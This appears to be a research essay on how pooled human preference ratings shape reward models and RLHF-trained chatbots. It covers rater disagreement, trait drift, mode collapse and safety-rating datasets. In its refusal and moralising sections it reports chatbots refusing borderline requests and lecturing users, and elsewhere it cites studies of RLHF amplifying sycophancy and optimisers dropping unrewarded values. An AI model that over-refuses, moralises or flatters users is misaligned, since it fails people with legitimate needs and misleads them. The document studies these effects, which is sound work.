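Half of a group of raters might give specificity a weight of +2 and insight +1, while the other half give them +1 and +2. The raters would split evenly over the workout plans, and the two plans would get equal scores. But every rater likes both properties, and each property would have a pooled weight of about 1.4 in minimal pairs, so the equal scores wouldn't mean that either property had been cancelled out.

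Cao and colleagues also tested seven human raters on 21 cases chosen because models disagreed about them. The raters agreed on the winner 58% of the time and on the attributes 93% of the time, but the cases are too few to show how common this is among human raters. Among model judges that chose different winners, agreement was much lower on some important attributes, at 64% on factual accuracy and 66% on whether the final answer was correct. Some apparent differences in preference may therefore be disagreements about facts.

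Disagreement over a pair of answers doesn't prove that the raters belong to opposing groups. MultiPref gave each pair to two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could produce a similar figure. If every rater, expert or not, picked the better-liked answer 80% of the time, the experts and crowdworkers would contradict each other in about 11% of such cases.

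The individual ratings in these datasets can separate some of these explanations. They show which pairs split raters evenly and which had a majority. Where a dataset records who made each choice, they can also show whether the same people keep taking the same side. But Zhang and colleagues' averages combine all divided pairs and include no weight for verbosity, format or refusal, so they are equally consistent with a property having zero weight or a small positive one.

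The same study examines one contested property more directly, though with a language model as judge instead of a trained reward model. On divided MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. So at least one automatic scorer clearly favored one kind of answer where people disagree. Its preference may come from its own earlier training, and is weak evidence of what a reward model would learn from these particular raters.

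### Splits that researchers planted

Simulated raters have known preferences, because the researcher chooses them. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used UltraFeedback's separate helpfulness and honesty scores to create two artificial raters. One always picked the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The researchers removed the pairs of answers on which the two agreed or had no preference, then trained a single Bradley-Terry reward model on both raters' remaining choices. It predicted 49.8% of choices correctly when built on GPT-2 and 47.2% when built on Llama 2. A model that first inferred the rater's type from a few of their other choices got about 75% right.

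When two equally common kinds of rater disagree on every pair, any reward model that ignores who is rating will have an accuracy near 50%, because each of its choices matches one kind of rater and not the other. An accuracy of 50% therefore doesn't prove that the raters' opposing preferences cancelled out in training. A model with an enormous weight on helpfulness would be as accurate as one with no weight on it. The size of the score gaps would distinguish the two models, but the reported results are accuracies.

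In their other language dataset, two artificial raters ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and the worst but not on the order of the two in between. The pooled model built on GPT-2 correctly predicted 95% of all choices but only 63% of those on the contested pairs. The model learned the rest of the ranking despite this disagreement, which fits the idea that raters can cancel each other out on one property while the score still distinguishes answers by others. Accuracy on the contested pairs was probably above 50% because the raters' choices were unevenly represented, since Poddar and colleagues note that their datasets were imbalanced and that a pooled model can beat guessing by siding with the larger group.

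In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) simulated raters who disagreed about many properties at once. They defined 13 features that a program can measure, such as an answer's length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the question. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each feature, with a weight of +1 or −1. The researchers varied the probability that a rater would like a feature and trained a small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2B, on about 61,000 pairs. The pooled model's accuracy on new raters fell as this probability approached 50%. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because no model can predict an unfamiliar rater's choices well when likes and dislikes are equally common.

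Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the pooled model still contained usable information about the features. They froze everything except its last layer and refitted that layer to each new rater, using ten of the rater's choices. The refitted model did about as well as the original. Another model, which was trained with rater identities and learned 32 general features from the raters' choices, reached about 70% accuracy after the same ten examples. They take this as a sign that pooled training does not produce features that capture how people differ.

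If this interpretation is right, a reward model may not only give a contested property no weight but also fail to represent it in a form that is easy to recover. But the refitted layer had 1,024 coefficients to set from ten choices, while the other model had 32, and that difference alone might explain the layer's failure. Raters in this test also liked each feature 70% of the time, so the opposing preferences would not have cancelled completely, and the pooled model still had a majority preference to learn.

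Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the learned scores directly, but in a simulation that did not use written answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used real text, but their reward models were given the rater's objective, information that pooling removes.

### Ratings from real groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a test on real groups. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Raters gave different scores in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

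The researchers then used DPO to train separate language models on each group's ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White raters' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black raters' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's. Differences between groups can therefore affect the trained model when a developer trains on each group's ratings separately.

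In the same experiment, models trained on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, roughly three per answer, so some of the benefit may come from having more training examples.

Ali and colleagues did not combine two opposed groups and measure how the weight of a property changed, and their groups may not have had opposite preferences. Men and women differed in how toxic they found an answer, but neither group necessarily wanted toxicity. Pooling their ratings would more likely reduce the weight on toxicity than remove it. Agreement on toxicity was also low within each group, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

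A direct test would be to recruit two groups of people known to have opposite preferences about one property, train a reward model on their combined choices, and measure the property's weight with minimal pairs. No published study appears to have done this. The case for cancellation in real reward models therefore rests on the mathematics of the training rule and on simulations. The mathematics is reliable if raters are evenly balanced, but only data from real raters can show how often they come close to balance, and on which properties.

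## What training does to a property the reward ignores

If half the raters want verdicts and the other half object to them, a reward model may give verdicts no weight. A language model trained with that reward starts out giving verdicts as often as the reference model does, and rewards for other properties can then change that frequency a lot. A neutral reward therefore doesn't imply that the language model will give a verdict half the time.

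### What equal scores preserve

In symbols, the optimum of training described earlier is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model writes answer y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes it, and ∝ means "proportional to". As before, r is the score, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Two answers with the same score therefore stay in the same proportion as before training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty doesn't change this. Suppose the reference model writes the dementia answer with a verdict four times as often as its minimal pair without one. If the two score the same, the trained model at the optimum will keep that ratio at any β.

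### How an unrewarded property can spread

Most answers differ in more than one property. Suppose the reference model gives a verdict in 30% of its answers to the dementia question. Raters split evenly on verdicts but all like clear organisation, so a well-organised answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Among the reference model's answers, 60% of those with a verdict are well organised, compared with 30% of those without. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the probability of each well-organised answer by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

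| Kind of answer | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, well organised | 18% | 38% | 46% |
| Verdict, poorly organised | 12% | 3% | 0% |
| No verdict, well organised | 21% | 44% | 54% |
| No verdict, poorly organised | 49% | 14% | 0% |
| **All answers with a verdict** | **30%** | **42%** | **46%** |

Verdicts became more common because they tend to occur in well-organised answers, even though the reward model would give equal scores to two answers that differed only in whether they included a verdict. If instead 30% of answers with verdicts and 60% of those without were well organised, verdicts would fall to 21% at β = 0.5 and to 18% in the limit.

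The increase stops at 46% because the reference model can also write well-organised answers without a verdict. But a real reward covers many qualities, and their effects multiply. If five rewarded qualities each appeared in 60% of answers with verdicts and 30% of answers without, and were otherwise unrelated to one another, verdicts would rise from 30% to 84% at β = 0.5.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule that the change in a property's frequency equals its covariance with the multiplier e^(r/β) across the reference model's answers, divided by the average multiplier. An ignored property therefore keeps its old frequency only if answers with and without it have the same average multiplier. This holds when the property is unrelated to everything the reward model rewards.

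Training can change how often a property appears even when answers with and without it have the same average score. Suppose answers with a verdict score 0 half the time and 2 the other half, while answers without one always score 1. Both groups average 1, but at β = 0.5 the average multiplier is 27.8 for the first group and 7.4 for the second, so verdicts rise from 30% to 62% of answers. Strong training favours the group with the highest-scoring answers, even if that group also has the lowest-scoring ones.

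### Experiments on unrewarded traits

Shapira and colleagues tested whether score gaps predict the direction of change, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had another language model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score. On questions where agreement had scored higher, choosing from more candidates made agreement more common, and on the rest it made agreement less common. The reward models may have rewarded agreement itself, so this experiment supports the rule about direction but does not isolate a property the reward ignores.

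Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, come closer to isolating a property the reward ignores. They show that the change in a trait at each training step follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

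In their main experiment, they trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than chance with four options, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the trained model's answers.

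This goes further than the formula for the optimum predicts. The formula applies to each question separately, and following a wrong suggestion earns no reward. The network seems to have learned to follow suggestions on all questions because doing so was rewarded on enough of them. A language model could likewise learn to give verdicts on questions where they accompany good answers, then also give them on questions where they don't. But following a suggestion is a useful shortcut for a network that can't do the sum, so the result may exaggerate what happens to a trait that merely accompanies good answers.

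Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 patterns of internal activity in a larger model while training it on arithmetic word problems. The patterns that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger within a few steps, those that correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker, and the unrelated ones mostly stayed the same. The researchers had picked the most strongly correlated patterns they could find, so the sizes of these changes are weak evidence about a typical trait. In both experiments the reward came from an automatic check of the answer, so this kind of drift doesn't require human raters.

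### When properties compete for space

An ignored property can also disappear almost completely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several quantities and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They assume that:

- all the quantities draw on a limited resource, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another;
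- the person always wants more of each quantity;
- each quantity has a lowest possible level;
- the machine pursues its objective all the way.

They prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every quantity omitted from its objective will be at its lowest level. Otherwise the machine could reduce an omitted quantity a little, use the freed resource for something in the objective, and score higher.

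Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. None of these four quantities can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the objective is the sum of only the first two, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. An even division would have given 5 of each, a total of 20. A second theorem covers cases where an omitted quantity can fall much further. If extreme changes in any direction are either impossible or undesirable, the person can end up worse off by any amount.

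In a written answer, the scarce resource is usually length. Suppose a developer limits answers about a painkiller to 150 words, raters' preferences about caveats cancel out, and replacing the caveat with a practical tip adds one point to the score. If the reference model includes the caveat 30% of the time, the trained model would include it 5.5% of the time with β at 0.5 and about once in 50,000 answers with β at 0.1. The drift was limited in the earlier example because answers without a verdict could still earn the full reward, but here an answer with a caveat can never score as high as the best answer without one.

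These assumptions often fail for text. A sentence giving a verdict takes about as much room as one declining to give it, so neither crowds out other content. Without a length limit, the model can add the tip and keep the caveat, and because raters overall tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model fitted to their choices may not penalise the extra length. The tip and the caveat compete for space again once the developer caps or penalises length.

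Training also seldom maximizes the reward fully, because the penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine must keep every quantity its objective omits at its starting level, improving a suitably chosen objective makes the person better off. The penalty is a loose version of that restriction, and it gets looser as β falls.

The assumption that the person wants more of everything fits worst when raters have opposing preferences. If raters are evenly split on caveats, half of them will be pleased to see caveats go. The proof that quantities omitted from the reward fall to their minimum doesn't depend on this assumption, so a property can still vanish when preferences for and against it cancel out. But only the raters who wanted the property are worse off, and a separate argument is needed to show that their loss outweighs the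 others' gain.

### Loss of variety

If the reference model sometimes gives a verdict and sometimes doesn't, there are several reasons to expect training to narrow that mixture, though the trained model might keep it.

Raters prefer typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that a pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, was more likely to write. The effect had a weight of 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with one such model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of the effect may be a preference for good prose.

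If the reward includes a bonus of α·log π_ref(y) for typicality, the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) now stands for the rest of the score. An exponent above 1 strengthens whatever the reference model already tends to do. Suppose it has only two possible answers, one with a verdict at 30% and one without at 70%, and they tie on everything except typicality. The answer with a verdict falls to 16% if α equals β, and to 1.4% if α is four times β. So even when raters' preferences about verdicts cancel exactly, a shared taste for the familiar can settle the matter in favour of the reference model's usual choice.

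Another reason is that real networks don't reach the ideal optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that can't represent the ideal mixture of answers. When β is very small, such a network does better by concentrating on a few answers that reliably earn reward than by matching the reference model's proportions. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward creates the pressure towards a few outcomes, while the penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The limit of 46% in the worked example is therefore a poor forecast for a model trained with almost no penalty. If training narrows the model to a single well-organised answer, users will get a verdict either every time or never.

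Variety can also shrink before preference training begins. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six language models, without a reward, on answers that people in different countries had given to the World Values Survey. They then had the models answer as people from those countries. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 on a measure of how much answers differ between countries. Afterwards they all scored below 11, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. On a question about attending religious services, the fine-tuned models concentrated on the most common answer, which only 39% of people had chosen. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the data.

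### Who decides in the raters' place

When raters' preferences about a property cancel out, how often it appears in the model's output depends on the pretraining text, the example answers the developer used in earlier fine-tuning, and the other properties the reward favours. Other people chose these for reasons unrelated to the property.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the influence of the example answers. They asked models 550 questions about contested topics at successive points in training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and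 the supporting share by 15. The choice of dataset largely determined the model's stance, though whoever chose it probably didn't intend that.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard data then changed little because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When they built pairs that did differ in values, preference training could shift the model's stances. But standard data still had some effect. When they trained on UltraFeedback, each of three methods lowered the neutral share on each of three topics, by 5 to 24 points. The direction of the shift depended on the method. On immigration, training against a reward model raised the supporting share by 11 points, while DPO raised the opposing share by 10. If the paired answers hardly differed in stance, a correlated property such as directness may have driven these changes, though they did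 not test for that.

Later training can also weaken a trait that a developer has deliberately trained into a model, even when nothing in the reward opposes it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on models trained to have two preferences, one for cheese and one for America. After further reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, with no reward opposing either preference, the cheese preference was between 90.0% and 99.7%, but the pro-America preference ranged from 18.8% to 89.0%.

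Pretraining can also affect such a property through the reward model, which developers usually build from a pretrained language model too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across all ten, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models. It also appeared and persisted when they trained their own reward models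 on identical data.

When raters are evenly split over a property, training should pull the reward model's leaning for or against it towards zero on the kinds of question they compared, because any other weight would predict their choices less well. The ratings don't correct the leaning on other kinds of question. A reward model could therefore be neutral about verdicts on dementia care, where raters disagreed, and still favour them on a question about divorce that no rater saw.

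## Offence, harm and refusal as properties that divide raters

Researchers have often asked large, varied groups of people whether a text or image is harmful, and the answers differ a good deal. Many of these disagreements are between people who object to something and people who don't mind it. Someone who doesn't mind a slur in an answer may not want one there, and indifferent raters weaken a preference without cancelling it. Disagreement about offensive language, risky advice or refusals therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model will learn to ignore them.

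### From harm ratings to preferences

DICES is a Google dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 US raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters.

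The White raters who called the reply safe probably missed the reference to lynching or thought it harmless, rather than wanting a chatbot to be cheerful about lynching. Suppose that everyone who called the reply unsafe gives its cheerfulness a weight of −2, and everyone else gives it 0. The pooled weight would then be −1.19 in a pool of raters like the Black group and −0.56 in a pool like the White group, so the penalty would be about half as large but would not disappear.

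Refusals work differently. A rater who sees no harm in a request will normally want the chatbot to answer it, because a refusal leaves the user with nothing. A simple way to write this is:

weight of answering = u − c·h

Here h is the harm the rater sees in answering, from 0 to 1, c is how much the rater minds harm, and u is the value the rater places on the help. Suppose u is 1.5 and c is 3 for every rater. A rater who puts the harm at 0.2 gives answering a weight of +0.9, and one who puts it at 0.8 gives it −0.9. These two raters have the same values and want opposite things only because they disagree about the harm. In the lynching example, u is about zero because the cheerfulness does nothing for the user, so no rater has a positive weight.

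Most of the studies below measure something like h, but not u or c. To infer preferences from their results, one has to assume that raters would apply the same judgement of harm when choosing between two answers, that they would find the safer answer acceptable, and that they use the rating scale in the same way. A rater who scores every answer one point higher than another rater does may still rank the answers in the same order, and so make the same choices.

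For this reason, how strongly a group responds to severity is more useful to know than how harsh it is on average. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* compares this responsiveness across groups in two public datasets. In DICES, the groups responded to severity in the same direction, but some responded more strongly than others. Homan and colleagues estimate that the chance of an Indigenous rater calling a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, it rises by 11 percentage points. The figures are rough because only ten raters were Indigenous, but differences of this kind would weaken a penalty on harm and could not cancel it.

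### How far apart the groups are

The full DICES data cover 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Homan and colleagues analysed ratings from 252 people in the United States and India, with at least 60 raters for each conversation. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. The researchers estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White raters. Younger raters were also more likely to see a problem.

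The overall safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) combine many properties. A rater counted as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 or more questions, which ranged from inciting hatred to promoting a brand. A gap between groups on the overall rating therefore doesn't show which property caused it.

Later studies with more balanced groups found small differences. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected the DIVE dataset, in which 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The images were sexually explicit, violent or biased, and the raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Women were more likely than men to give the higher harm score (a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference). For Black raters compared with White raters,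 the probability was 0.57. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreement must be within these groups.

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with text in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 people in the United States score 150 requests to a chatbot, chosen to be mostly borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Features of the request explained 27% of the variation in scores. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones.

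Yet individual raters differed in predictable ways. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a rater's own scores on 100 requests, its predictions for 50 others were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 points when they showed it the group's average scores instead. An auditor who compares only men with women, or conservatives with liberals, could therefore miss much of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement is inconsistency. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

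Differences between countries look larger at first. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings of the offensiveness of about 4,500 social media comments from 4,309 people in 21 countries. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and took each region's majority verdict. Regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, a gender or a sexual orientation. The standard deviation of the eight verdicts averaged 0.47 for these comments, 0.41 for randomly selected comments and 0.31 for comments with moral language.

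Some comments split the regions four against four. One complaint about transgender athletes offended most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania, but not in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere or East Asia. This split follows no obvious cultural line, and chance may explain much of it, since each region's verdict could come from as few as three raters. If every rater had decided by tossing a coin, the regions would split four against four 27% of the time, and the standard deviation of their verdicts would average at least 0.46.

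The data show some real differences between regions. In six of the eight regions, agreement among a region's own raters was 15% to 36% higher than their agreement with outsiders. But agreement within every region was low, at 0.14 or less. The raters also judged only whether a comment was offensive, so their ratings don't show whether those who weren't offended liked it.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) re-analysed eight safety datasets, including DICES, DIVE and D3CODE. They grouped raters into cultural zones, sets of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after allowing for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. They also estimate that raters chosen without regard to culture would label about 10% of the items safe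 even though one cultural group finds them unsafe.

The majority outvotes raters who object because each item gets a single majority label. Comparisons between answers preserve more of a minority's objection, as long as the other raters are indifferent between the answers.

### Derogatory language and dialect

The clearest evidence on offensive language comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 people in the United States rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five contained harmless swearing, and five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The researchers also measured raters' attitudes, including racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

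Raters with stronger racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and conservatives found them less offensive than liberals did (−0.37). But Black and White raters both found the posts offensive on average and differed a little over how offensive, rating them 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

The reward model is therefore likely to keep a negative weight on derogatory language that nobody requested. Raters who care less will weaken this penalty, which harms the people the language targets because other rewarded properties can then outweigh it more easily. But when a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group, some raters will want the joke, so their preferences could cancel those of raters who object to it.

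The pattern in Sap and colleagues' data reverses for dialect. Raters with stronger racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist, with a correlation of 0.09. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six people to a post, and conservatives found the dialect posts both more offensive and more racist. Raters with these attitudes were also more tolerant of anti-Black content, so a pool with more of them would probably produce a reward model that penalises anti-Black content less and African American English more.

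No rater in either study was asked whether they would like a chatbot to use the dialect. Some speakers might, at least when they have used it themselves, while others might find it patronising. Black and White raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, so it would be wrong to assume that opinion divides by race. The evidence is thin, but if speakers do want a chatbot to use the dialect, they seem more likely to be outvoted than to cancel out other raters' preferences, because they are a minority in most pools and other raters have little reason to favour it. They would then get a chatbot that avoids their dialect or treats it as rude.

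Swearing could also divide raters. More traditional raters tended to find harmless swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), while a casual user may enjoy it, though the study did not measure enjoyment.

### Refusing a borderline request

Raters' preferences about refusal are more likely to cancel out than their preferences about any kind of offensive language, because raters who see little harm in a request usually want an answer. Li and colleagues' scores are fairly close to h in the formula above, since they told raters to imagine that the chatbot gives a helpful and accurate response. One of the requests that divided raters most was about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A nurse or researcher might need the answer, but someone in crisis might misuse it.

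Raters' opposing preferences usually cancel exactly only by coincidence, but refusals are an exception. Raters want plainly harmless requests answered and plainly dangerous ones refused. As requests become gradually more harmful, the pooled weight of answering must therefore change from positive to negative, passing through zero. This zero would reflect shared indifference if raters agreed about which requests lie there, but Li and colleagues found that scores varied more among requests with moderate to fairly high levels of harm.

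If u is again 1.5 and c is 3, and half the raters see 0.3 more harm than the average while half see 0.3 less, the pooled weight of answering is +0.50 for a request with an average harm of 0.3, zero at 0.5, and −0.50 at 0.7. Cancellation therefore affects requests within a band of average harm. The band's position depends on how much raters value help and how much they mind harm, and these studies measured neither.

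Where the band falls also depends on who is rating. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) examined how users react to different safety responses. In one of its analyses, a direct refusal had a coefficient of −4.18, compared with −0.18 for requests that tend to trigger offensive language. People acting as users seem to dislike refusals strongly, so their ratings will tend to move the band towards more harmful requests, while raters told by a developer to look for harm will move it the other way. Zhang and colleagues found that raters choosing between actual answers split over whether a model should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government.

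When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, their preferences will most likely cancel out, and earlier training then largely determines whether it refuses. If it refuses, people with good reasons for asking don't get help. If it answers, it may harm a vulnerable user or someone outside the conversation who never gets to rate it, such as a person the user wants to track down.

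### Sexual content and warnings

Li and colleagues found that sexual content raised some raters' harm scores more than others'. The effect was stronger among raters who considered religion important and among those who valued power and authority over universal concern for others. But the differences were tiny. A one-standard-deviation increase in religiosity changed the effect of sexual content by 0.02 standard deviations. This is evidence that raters differ in how much sexual content concerns them, but only weak evidence that they form two opposed camps.

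Whether the user asked for sexual content matters more. Few raters are likely to want it in an answer about tax, and those who don't mind it would only weaken the penalty. If a user asks for an erotic story or frank advice about sex, leaving the content out means failing the request, so raters can have directly opposite preferences. In a general pool that includes many people who see harm in such material, raters who want it included seem somewhat more likely to be outvoted than to cancel out the others. Adults who want the fiction or need the advice then lose out. On a platform for adult fiction, most raters would probably favour including the content.

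None of these studies tested warnings, so any conclusion about them has to rest on the earlier painkiller example, in which indifferent raters dilute the warning's weight and a faint dislike among the majority can cancel it. Raters also generally like longer answers, which favours including a warning. The warning's weight is therefore probably diluted where the developer doesn't penalise length, and cancelled or outvoted where the developer does, and both outcomes leave the people at risk worse off.

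The wording of the instructions could change this result. In DIVE, raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it. Their scores for others were higher and differed less between groups. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man fell from 0.55 to 0.52, and the figure for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Raters who don't need a warning may still see that other readers do, so warnings may keep more of their weight in the reward model if a developer asks raters to choose on behalf of all users rather than for themselves.

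### Moralising inside a refusal

A chatbot can simply refuse a request, or it can also explain why the request is wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons that language models gave when they did not comply with harmful requests. It found that 70% of the reasons were ethical and 23% of the responses were bare refusals. The rest cited a policy or a lack of ability. An ethical reason can be a short clause or a lecture, so 70% is an upper limit on how often these models moralise.

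Raters could easily disagree about whether a refusal should give a moral reason. One may find a refusal without a reason rude, while another may feel that a chatbot shouldn't judge the user. Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed about different ways of declining, though their examples often differ in more than moral tone. Harm ratings don't help with this question, because both kinds of refusal withhold the dangerous information and a rater could call both perfectly safe.

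The training data probably contain the relevant comparisons. If a developer drew two refusals at random from a set with these proportions, one would be ethical and the other bare about 32% of the time. It would then be hard to attribute a weight near zero to a lack of such pairs, although two samples from the same model may well be more alike than two refusals drawn at random.

Moralising is the property in this section for which raters' preferences most plausibly cancel out across a wide range of requests, since neither side has an obvious majority. This judgement is based on the structure of the disagreement, and a test with minimal pairs could overturn it. If the preferences do cancel and chatbots keep moralising, it will mainly hurt users who asked in good faith.

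### What separate safety rules settle

In clear cases, developers don't leave safety to pooled preferences. They write policies, employ specialists and add separate safety signals to the reward. Raters mostly agree about these cases anyway. Li and colleagues included a few plainly harmful requests as a check, and these scored 92 out of 100 on average, while plainly benign ones scored 7. The models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* failed to comply with 95% of requests about violent crimes.

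Developers can also use expert labels in place of a crowd's. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd majority's in 34% of the 350 DICES conversations that both groups labelled. In 30% of the 350, the expert label was unsafe and the crowd majority's was safe. If a developer trains on the expert labels, disagreement within the crowd has little effect on what the reward model learns from those conversations.

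The rules give less protection when a request is borderline. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, non-compliance fell to 47% for specialised advice, and overall compliance ranged from 8% for one model to 38% for another. Raters trained in a policy still disagree. Rastogi and colleagues took their images from a collection that five policy-trained raters had already judged, and prioritised those on which the five raters and the image's submitter had split three to three.

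Separate safety systems can also learn from divided raters. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of other raters. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, a developer who adds a toxicity score to the reward may also be adding one group's view of toxicity.

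Finally, a rule that tells a chatbot when to refuse may leave open how it should refuse. A policy that forbids instructions for self-harm may not specify whether to tell a nurse which objects patients use to harm themselves, add a warning, or explain why her question is troubling. Unless the developer also writes rules for those choices, they depend on ratings from people who may want opposite things.

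## Moral, political and religious content that divides raters

Several researchers have asked people which chatbot answers they prefer on divisive subjects such as God, abortion and what children owe their parents. These choices are more direct evidence of what people want than harm ratings are. People do choose differently, but for most of the properties measured, clearly more people prefer one side. For some properties, the usual training data contain few pairs of answers that could reveal a split.

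### A split that ordinary pairs can't show

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran the largest of these studies and released a dataset called Community Alignment. They started from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security, often accompanied by distrust of outsiders) to self-expression values (including environmental protection, gender equality and a say in public decisions).

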